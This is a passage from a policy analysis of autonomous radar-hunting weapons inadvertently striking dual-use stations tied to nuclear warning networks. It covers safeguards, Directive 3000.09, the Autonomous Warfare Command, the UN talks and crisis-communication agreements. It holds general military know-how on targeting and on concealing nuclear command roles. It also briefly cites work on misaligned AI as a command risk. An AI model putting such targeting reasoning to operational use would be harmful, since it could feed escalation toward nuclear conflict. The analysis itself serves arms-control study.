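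| Human approval for certain emitters | A misidentification that someone with more information would recognise | Hasty approval, or a role that nobody knows |
| Abort when the link is lost | An attack that the operator can no longer stop | Errors made while the link works |
| Different software across the force | One software fault in every weapon | Faults in target data that all the weapons share |

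Planners can study a small area more closely than a long coast, and a short time limit gives mobile radars less time to move into it. Limiting the area and time does little to protect a station that is already inside the area and that planners mistake for an ordinary one. In the earlier example, one of fifty identical radars fed the warning network, and thirty weapons that each destroyed a different radar had a 60 percent chance of hitting it. Halving the area and sending fifteen weapons would reduce that chance to 30 percent, but only because the attacker would destroy half as many radars.

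A commander can also limit a weapon's targets to radars that are guiding missiles. These usually transmit differently from radars that are searching the sky, so the weapon could ignore the search radars. A nuclear warning network probably has more use for search data, so this rule might spare more dual-use systems than a list of radar models would. However, it would leave the defender able to see the attacker's aircraft coming, and it would not protect a station that both searched and guided missiles.

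For the most sensitive types of radar, the weapon could require an operator's approval before attacking. It would send the measured signal and the position of its source, which the operator could check against intelligence too secret to load into a small drone. The list of sensitive types would have to be short to leave the operator enough time for each request. An operator who receives thirty requests in an hour has two minutes for each, but one who receives three has twenty. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected Hamas targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

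The operator cannot approve or stop an attack once the defender has jammed the link. The safest rule is for the weapon to break off its attack when it loses contact, but the defender could then protect every radar on the coast by jamming, which is one of the problems autonomy is meant to solve. A commander might accept a weaker rule, under which a weapon that has lost contact may still attack radars that are guiding missiles but must not attack the sensitive types.

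It also matters who can switch such rules off. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes human subordinates as a safety valve because they can question an order that does not fit what they see. Automation removes this check when a lead drone receives an order to suppress a sector's air defences and divides the targets among a swarm. Torges is mainly concerned with hacking, coups and misaligned AI, but one proposed remedy, letting weapons refuse orders on a few narrow grounds, could also protect dual-use systems if those grounds included a target being on the no-strike list. Torges expects resistance to this kind of check because it constrains the commanders who would have to agree to it.

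### Why a no-strike list can miss the station

Before diving, a weapon with a no-strike list estimates its target's position and compares it with the stored exclusion zones. The zones must be wider than the likely navigation error, which may grow if the defender jams satellite navigation. Mobile radars can leave their zones, and a listed address can be wrong, as it was for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

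A more basic problem is that the attacker cannot list a site for a nuclear role it does not know about. Suppose its intelligence services have a 70 percent chance of discovering which of the fifty radars feeds the warning network. Even a list that works perfectly would then only reduce the chance of hitting that radar from 60 to 18 percent.

The list is also sensitive. If a weapon crashed without exploding, the defender might recover the list and learn how much the attacker knew about its nuclear command system. The defender could also protect ordinary radars by moving them into the exclusion zones. The attacker could encrypt the list to make it harder to read, and mix the nuclear entries with hospitals and dams to disguise their purpose.

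The defender itself could reveal the station's nuclear role, but this would help an attacker that wanted to disable its nuclear command system. Suppose that, after disclosure, such an attacker would certainly destroy the station, while an attacker with purely conventional aims would spare it. In the example, either attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying the station if the defender says nothing. Disclosure therefore makes the loss of the station less likely if the defender thinks there is a less than 60 percent chance that the attacker is trying to disable its nuclear command system.

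Suppose a conventional campaign has only a 2 percent chance of hitting a buried relay. Disclosing the relay would make sense only if the defender put the chance that an attacker would then hunt for it below 2 percent. On this reasoning, a state should consider disclosing the nuclear systems that look like ordinary targets and keep quiet about the rest.

The comparison makes disclosure look safer than it is, because the defender cannot take the information back after the war, and a hostile attacker could wait for the worst moment to use it. The attacker might also disbelieve the disclosure, since the defender could try to protect all fifty radars by calling them all nuclear. Acton suggests a less specific disclosure, in which a government publicly warns opponents about the risks of attacking its dual-use systems. He thinks such a warning could be more useful than the American nuclear threat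 of 2018 if its language were less bellicose. It might make an attacker more careful without telling it where to look, but it would not give a weapon any coordinates to avoid.

### Limiting a shared fault

Using different software in different weapons can limit the effect of one fault, but the benefit is less clear than it seems. In the earlier example, a campaign of 1,000 strikes had a 1 percent chance of starting with a shared fault that would cause about ten mistaken hits. Suppose the attacker gives half of its weapons a second version of the software, written by another team, with a separate 1 percent chance of a similar fault.

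| | One version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some weapons have a fault | 1% | 2% |
| Expected mistaken hits if one version is faulty | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of three or more mistaken hits | 1% | 1.7% |
| Chance of ten or more mistaken hits | 0.5% | 0.07% |

The second version makes a very large cluster of mistaken hits much rarer but a small cluster more likely. This may be a bad trade if two or three hits are enough to convince the defender that it is under deliberate attack.

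Introducing new software gradually is more promising. If the attacker first used the faulty version for 100 strikes, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one mistaken hit. Finding the cause could then prevent about nine more. But there would be a 37 percent chance of no mistaken hits in the trial, and the attacker might then install the faulty software in every weapon. The method also depends on someone quickly finding out what the first weapons hit.

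Neither approach helps if all the weapons load the same faulty emitter library or target database. Torges recommends limiting how much of a force any one part of the command network can reach, and avoiding vulnerabilities shared by the whole force. This could mean sending target-data updates to a few weapons first, or preventing one order from releasing hundreds of them.

### Reviewing war plans and target data

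Planners can check what else a radar does months before a war, when they have more than two minutes to do so. Acton wrote in 2018 that managing inadvertent escalation tended to fall "between the bureaucratic cracks" in the Pentagon. He proposed making a senior official responsible for it, probably the under secretary of defense for policy, who already checks that war plans follow civilian guidance. The official would ensure, probably through regular reviews, that commanders and civilian leaders considered escalation risks when planning wars, buying weapons and managing crises.

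For the coastal campaign, the official's staff could ask how many radars in the search area might also feed strategic warning, whether the aircraft could take another route, and who would have the authority to stop the weapons. They would not have to examine every radar. If the intelligence services did not know the answer to the first question, the staff could still make the commander justify sending the weapons despite the uncertainty.

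A review might also reduce the need for such strikes. Acton's example is the defence of the Baltic states, where in 2019 NATO had few forces and relied on rapid reinforcement. He thought that in a war the United States would probably attack targets deep inside Russia, including sensors and command links, to give the reinforcements time to arrive. A larger peacetime force in the region could make those attacks less necessary. Russia would consider the force provocative, so NATO would be accepting more tension in peacetime for less risk of escalation in a war.

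After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. This check may reveal that an old database entry conflicts with a newer image. But a radar's nuclear role may not appear in any record, and then there would be no conflict to flag.

A database entry for each radar or relay station could at least list the other users of its data or mark them "unknown", and a person could review the unknown cases before any weapon received them. Most entries would probably be marked "unknown" at first. A commander who needed hundreds of targets by morning would be tempted to ignore the label, so it would help only if someone had the authority to hold those targets back.

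### Changing the defender's network

The defender is better placed than the attacker to know which stations matter, though it may not have worked this out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for independent, periodic reviews in every nuclear-armed state of how nuclear and related systems, now including AI, could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The proposal is mainly about AI in a state's own nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis and targeting, but such a review could also reveal that an ordinary air-defence station had become important to nuclear warning.

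The defender could build sensors and links only for nuclear operations, so that an opponent would have no conventional reason to attack them. This would protect a radar from an autonomous weapon only if the weapon could distinguish it from conventional radars. A Harpy would still attack a nuclear-only radar that transmitted the same pulses as the air-defence radars around it. The defender would therefore have to put the radar well away from conventional targets or give it a recognisable signal.

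Either change could make the radar easier to single out for an attacker that wants to blind the nuclear warning network. While the radar is one of fifty identical ones, such an attacker must identify it or destroy them all. Separation could also remove some of the caution that an opponent feels when any air-defence radar might have a nuclear role.

A mistaken hit on a nuclear-only radar would be rarer but more alarming, because the defender would be less likely to believe it was a mistake.

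Separation therefore seems to suit the United States better than Russia or China. American leaders have less reason to fear a disarming strike, and separate sensors would remove the conventional military reason for the Russian attack on missile defences in Acton's example. Russia and China worry more about an opponent finding and destroying their nuclear forces, so they have more reason to keep their nuclear command systems hard to identify. The United States would have to pay for two sets of sensors, however, and its regional forces could lose useful warning of conventional missiles.

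Another option is to share the work among a larger number of simpler systems. If only one of the fifty radars supplied nuclear warning data, an attacker that destroyed thirty at random would have a 60 percent chance of cutting off the data. If any one of four radars could supply it, that chance would fall to 12 percent, but the chance of hitting at least one of the four would be 98 percent. The defender's leaders would probably still have the data they needed, but they would almost certainly see damage to their nuclear warning network. They would have to know in advance that losing one station was an expected result of a conventional air campaign.

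Simpler radars might also have a shorter range or track fewer objects, and each additional site needs communications, guards and maintenance. Acton concluded that every alternative to the present American arrangement had trade-offs and that the best design was far from clear. He was more certain that the United States should consider entanglement while replacing its nuclear command equipment, because it was unlikely to arrive at the best design by accident.

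Mobile backups would let the defender replace a lost station without keeping every spare in a known place. They are harder to attack with preset coordinates, but a weapon that homes on radar signals does not need coordinates. A mobile radar could stay silent until the fixed one failed, but it would become a target once it began transmitting. A mobile relay might also look like a theatre command vehicle, and a fixed exclusion zone could not move with it. Mobile systems therefore protect the defender better against losing its whole network than against a single mistaken strike.

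### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense directive covers several of the precautions an attacker could take. It requires realistic testing, including against opponents who use countermeasures. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch the weapon's functions on and off.

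Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The report must include the reason for the waiver, its duration and a description of the weapon.

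The directive has no separate rule for targets connected to an opponent's nuclear command system. Its testing requirements could help prevent misidentification, and its limits on time and area could keep a weapon from attacking at the wrong time or place. But a weapon could meet all these requirements, correctly identify the coastal radar inside the permitted area, and still destroy part of the nuclear warning network.

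Reviewers could ask about this risk, especially since one of the officials who must approve the weapons is the under secretary for policy, whom Acton had in mind. But they approve a type of weapon, not each mission, and the same weapon may be much riskier over one coast than another. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the reviewers consider. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

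The directive took effect in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes it as the first major update since 2012. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for another update and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains, requires annual reviews from then on. There was still no public sign of a new version in early December. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new rules sped up deployment, compressed testing or limited human judgment.

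CSIS wants the updated directive to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the directive's testing rules then applied to that software, reviewers would have a reason to check for stale data and missing information about dual-use sites before a drone received its targets.

Some AI companies have set their own limits, which the Pentagon has tried to remove. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It later took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A lawful-use standard would not by itself protect the coastal station, because a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is normally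 a lawful military target even if it also has a nuclear role.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Its main purpose is to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the American forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to combine buying equipment with operating it, so that troops, engineers and companies can adapt weapons quickly. A preparatory team called Project Agincourt is testing this approach, which would move decisions and money closer to frontline units. The military services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

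The command is part of a much larger expansion of autonomous warfare. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon has sought to triple its spending in this area, requesting $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt's leaders, in a memo of 30 November, set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the command's first permanent commander. They also planned to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

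None of the command's published tasks concerns nuclear command systems or inadvertent escalation. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the opponent spend more than the United States does. An officer working towards that goal would have no particular reason to delay a weapon's release so that analysts could check who else used a radar's data.

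The command could still make some safeguards easier to adopt. It could set common rules for lost links and no-strike lists so that each service would not have to design its own. A common emitter library would be riskier, because one wrong entry could reach the whole force. Letting frontline units adapt their own software would reduce that risk but could leave less time to test each change.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

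International rules could set similar limits for several militaries at once. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they considered whether to begin negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

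Most of the states involved appeared to want a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in support at the conference's halfway point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on the decision.

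The proposal became weaker during the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around its operative parts to show that they had not agreed on them. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, treaty supporters offered the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected even to that. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

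The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle its content or legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

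Neither the agreed wording nor the stronger versions that Løvold describes mention nuclear command systems. Delegates disagreed mainly about whether to start negotiations and whether the result would be binding. They also debated whether an agreement should restate existing humanitarian law or add new rules, but that law protects civilians and limits suffering in war rather than preserving nuclear stability. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* likewise attributes growing calls for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns. A treaty that limited autonomous weapons to small areas, short missions and narrow classes of target could still reduce mistaken strikes on nuclear systems, but it would do much less to prevent a strike on a correctly identified radar with a secret nuclear role.

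Løvold argues that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. This would free them from the consensus rule, but they could not compel the United States or Russia to join. A treaty without them would leave the two largest nuclear powers free to set their own rules for autonomous weapons, including in a war against each other.

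## How a crisis can be contained after the strike

After one of its weapons destroys the coastal station, the attacker may have only hours to persuade the defender's leaders that nobody meant to blind them. The attacker may not know it needs to do this, because if the strike was inadvertent, its own reports will list it as a success in which a radar of the right type stopped transmitting.

### The first day

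The first sign of trouble is therefore likely to come from the defender. It might protest, or the attacker's satellites might detect mobile missiles leaving their garrisons. To explain those movements, an officer would have to search recent strike reports.

Naming the station in a protest would save hours, but would also confirm its nuclear role and reveal a gap in the warning network. The defender could instead complain that a strike somewhere along a stretch of coast had affected strategic systems, and demand that attacks there stop. The attacker could act on that without learning which radar mattered, though it might suspect a trick to protect ordinary air defences.

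To find the cause, the attacker's staff would start with the weapon's last transmissions, if any got through. These might show where it was, which signal it had matched and when it dived. If the signal was not a type the commander had ordered the weapons to attack, every other weapon with the same software might make the same mistake. If it was, nothing had malfunctioned, and the staff would have to find out who else used the station's data, which could take much longer than a day. They would need to know how many of the thirty weapons were still in the air, and which could still receive an order, before they settled the cause.

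The theatre command should tell its own capital about the strike before the defender does. The officers who watch the defender's nuclear forces also need to know, or they may report missile dispersal as preparation for an attack when the strike provoked it. Allies operating over the same coast may have to stop their attacks too. The message to the defender should come from someone senior enough to reach its leaders within the hour, and a single office should handle all later statements. Contradictory American statements after the Belgrade bombing probably made that crisis harder to contain.

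The attacker's first message can be short and true even if nobody yet knows what caused the strike. It could give the place and time of the hit, promise an investigation and announce a halt to autonomous attacks in the area until a stated hour. A confident explanation would be riskier, because the attacker might later have to withdraw it.

### What the attacker can offer as proof

In the earlier Bayesian example, one hit left the defender's leaders 32 percent sure that they faced a deliberate campaign. To lower that figure much, the attacker needs to offer something that a deliberate attacker would be less willing to offer.

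A local pause in attacks might help persuade the defender that the strike was a mistake. Suppose that 80 percent of attackers who had struck by mistake would stop all attacks along the coast for a day, but only 20 percent of those trying to destroy the warning network would. A pause would then lower the estimated probability that the attacker was trying to destroy the network from 32 to 11 percent. The pause is persuasive because it puts the attacker at a disadvantage by giving the defender a day to repair radars and move missile batteries.

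A pause is less persuasive if the attacker already has what it wanted. An attacker trying to blind the defender would have to keep striking if the station was one of dozens, but could stop at once and lose very little if the station was the hub of the network. The pause would therefore prove almost nothing in the case where the damage was worst. Letting repair crews reach the station safely would be better evidence, because a deliberate attacker would not want it working again.

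Recalling the remaining weapons depends on a communications link that the defender may be jamming. The defender would have to stop jamming to let the recall through, which would also restore the attacker's control of its other weapons. If a recall is impossible, the attacker could announce when the weapons will run out of fuel. The defender could then switch off its radars until that time, since weapons that home on radar signals cannot find a radar that is off. But an attacker planning an air raid would also want the radars off, so the defender would probably suspect a trap.

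The attacker could also release the mission data it loaded into the weapon, including the search area, time limit and target types. The defender would suspect that the attacker had written the file after the strike. To address this, the attacker could send a neutral state a digital fingerprint of each file before launch. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. If the defender recovered a memory chip holding a file that matched the fingerprint, it would know that the orders predated the strike. The defender still would not know why the commander had chosen that search area, and a careful attacker could choose a wide one to look innocent.

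Compensation comes too slowly to help on the first day. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States agreed to pay China $4.5 million for the people killed and injured and $28 million for the embassy, but the two governments did not settle both sums until December, seven months after the bombing. On the first day an attacker can only promise money, and this does not show that the strike was an accident, because a deliberate attacker could make the same promise.

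### Agreements between the United States and Russia

The United States and Russia have the most agreements they could use in a crisis. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces their hotline to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which showed how much leaders needed prompt, direct contact. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, the two governments first used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Either government could use the hotline to send a message about the coastal station, but having the hotline does not oblige them to do so.

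A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each state to notify the other immediately if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications, and if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not limit this duty to peacetime or to particular weapons, so a conventional strike on these systems would plausibly count. But the duty falls on the defender, as the state that detects the interference. The attacker need not report what it hit, and the agreement does not forbid the strike. The agreement's main value would be to make the defender contact the attacker while the defender was still deciding how to respond.

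A 1973 agreement requires the two states to consult urgently whenever relations between them involve a risk of nuclear conflict. This requirement would apply after the strike, whatever its cause. The agreement also commits them not to use force against each other, but they would already have broken that commitment.

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1989) deals more directly with command systems. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling a state's forces. A force that detects such interference may tell the other side, which must end it quickly if it finds that its own activities are the cause. The definition does not distinguish nuclear from conventional networks, so the defender could complain about a damaged relay without admitting that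 the relay has a nuclear role.

These duties apply only in peacetime, when the two states' forces are operating close to each other, so the agreement would not cover a strike in the hypothetical war. It also leaves the right of self-defence intact. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* said in 1989 that it covered only unintentional acts, a description that fits a strike on a misclassified target better than one on a radar the commander meant to destroy.

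Russia Matters lists the hotline, the 1971 and 1989 agreements, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as in force in January 2020. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centers in 1987 to exchange notifications, not to manage crises. In November 2024 Russia used them to warn the United States about half an hour before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The warning supports the view in Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) that technical measures can survive extreme political tension. The report's example is a 1988 agreement to notify the other side of missile launches.

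The United States and Russia planned a joint centre for exchanging data on missile launches, but Pacific Forum reports that disputes over missile defence and trust prevented it from opening. A working centre might have helped a defender with a broken radar confirm that no missiles were coming, if the defender believed the data.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* explains that the treaty also barred the two countries from interfering with the satellites and other technical means they used to verify it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts could now take interference with an early-warning satellite as a sign of attack. The ban applied to means of verification rather than command systems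 in general, and would not have covered the coastal station.

### Channels between the United States and China

The United States and China have hotlines but much less agreement about when to use them. Their leaders set one up in 1998, and their defence ministries added another in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. In 1999, the two presidents did not speak by telephone until a week after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A delay like that would make a hotline useless on the first day of the hypothetical crisis.

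The United States and China tried to improve crisis communication in September 2026. Their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on it as soon as possible, according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026), which cites Chinese state television. The White House and China's State Council also announced a channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

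The quoted statements leave "incident" undefined. A strike caused by a faulty image classifier would seem to qualify. A drone that compares radar pulses with a stored list might not count as AI. And if that drone destroyed the type of radar its commander had named, the attacker might not see an incident to report.

### Agreements between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a hotline between the senior officers who direct their military operations. Those officers used it to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025, so it can work during a war. India reportedly did not use it in 2022 to explain its accidental BrahMos launch.

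Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan must each refrain from any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but not command posts or warning radars. Because the agreement refers to actions "aimed at" damage, it also does not clearly cover unintended damage.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, even after periods of fighting. This shows that hostile nuclear powers can tell each other where not to strike. However, reactors are hard to hide, so an enemy learns little from their coordinates, while it would learn a great deal from a list of relay stations with nuclear roles.

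A 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan requires each country to inform the other immediately of any accident with its own nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or lead to nuclear war. They extended it for five years in 2012 and again in 2017, but there is little public information about a later renewal. Even if the agreement is still in force, it would not apply to a conventional drone that hit the other side's command post.

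The table compares how these instruments would apply to the strike on the coastal station if the states concerned were the two sides in the war.

| Instrument | What it provides | Would it cover the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian hotline, 1963 | A direct channel between leaders | Only as a means of communication |
| US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | Notice of interference with missile warning | Plausibly, but the defender must give the notice |
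| US–Soviet agreement, 1973 | Consultation when nuclear conflict is a risk | Yes, but it prescribes no investigation or remedy |
| US–Soviet agreement, 1989 | An end to interference with command networks | No, because it applies only in peacetime |
| US–Chinese hotlines, 1998 and 2008 | Channels between leaders and defence ministries | Only as a means of communication |
| India–Pakistan military hotline | A channel between senior officers | Only as a means of communication |
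| India–Pakistan agreement, 1988 | No attacks on nuclear installations | No, because it does not list command systems |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2007 | Notice of accidents with nuclear weapons | No, because the drone is conventional |

### An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems

*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report by Horowitz and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed an agreement specifically for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. According to Russia Matters' summary of the 1972 agreement, warships must not simulate attacks on each other, ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance, and crews must use accepted signals when they manoeuvre nearby.

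These rules rely on captains who can judge a situation and talk to each other. An uncrewed vessel may have nobody on board to do either, so Horowitz and Scharre wanted states to agree in advance on how autonomous systems should behave, especially at sea and in the air. They hoped this would prevent some accidents and make it clearer whether a person had intended a system's actions. They also discussed marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of agreed areas.

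The proposal suits a drone that comes too close to a warship in peacetime better than one hunting radars in a war, because no commander will mark a drone that is trying to avoid anti-aircraft fire. An agreed exclusion area could protect the coastal station, but the defender would have to suggest one without giving away what was in it.

A wartime version of the 1989 agreement could focus on what happens after a strike. It might name duty officers on both sides, set a standard message for reporting where and when the strike occurred, and require a short halt to autonomous attacks in that area while the attacker investigates. The agreement's broad definition of command networks would let the defender invoke the procedure without explaining what the damaged site did.

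The defender would be tempted to report an incident just to halt an ordinary attack that was succeeding. The two states could limit this by allowing each side only a few halts, for example two a month. A defender that used one to save a few air-defence batteries would then have fewer left for a real emergency. The attacker could still use a halt to prepare its next raid, so each halt should be long enough to check the weapons but probably not much longer.

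States have sometimes given a rival this kind of information during a war. Russia Matters reports that American and Russian forces in Syria agreed on safety procedures for their aircrews and set up a ground communications link. The United States also told Russia where its special forces were so that Russia would not bomb them. But the two militaries were trying to avoid fighting each other, while the two sides in the hypothetical war would already be fighting.

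### Promises not to attack nuclear command systems

Some proposals would rule out deliberate attacks, which would make a mistaken one easier to recognise. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested that major powers agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi proposed keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). A practical advantage of such zones is that a state can see whether another spacecraft has come too close without needing to know what either satellite does.

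On land, the main difficulty is deciding which systems to protect. A promise that covered only equipment with no conventional use would leave out the coastal station. If the promise covered all dual-use equipment, a state could shield its ordinary air defences by connecting them to its nuclear network, and an attacker would be unlikely to accept that during a war.

A promise, like a no-strike list, could not protect a station if the attacker did not know its nuclear role. It might help after a strike by making a deliberate campaign seem less likely. In the earlier example, if the promise lowered the defender's initial suspicion from 5 to 1 percent, one hit would raise that suspicion to 8 percent instead of 32. This would help only if the defender believed the promise, and a second hit might destroy that belief.

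In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest that nuclear-armed states start more modestly, by identifying the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. Autonomous searches for radars near warning sites would be a sensible candidate. States could discuss this behaviour in general terms without exchanging a list of sites.

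At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. This could be a forum for containing a crisis, but a weak one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no time frame, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, adds that the dialogue has no venue or agenda. The passages of the declaration that Croucher quotes do not mention command systems or autonomous weapons.

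### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, Biden and Xi promised that people would control nuclear launches. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that calls for human control over them, although the United States and Russia voted against it. Both texts concern how a state runs its own nuclear forces, and neither restricts conventional drone strikes on another state's nuclear forces.

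Su and colleagues find that international discussion of AI and nuclear forces has centred on this kind of commitment, even though states have not agreed what human control means. Their own risk assessment also covers non-nuclear weapons that use AI and can attack nuclear command systems, and they point out that states without nuclear arsenals may have such weapons too.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls the human-control principle necessary but insufficient. He warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack in 2025. The public evidence on that fighting does not support his claim about India.

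Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A similar firebreak for conventional weapons could suspend autonomous attacks in an area as soon as the opponent reported damage to a strategic system, but it would stop only weapons that could still receive the order.

The newest pledge covers more than nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. The commander in the hypothetical war would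 have complied with the pledge as Bessent described it, because a person decided to release the thirty weapons.
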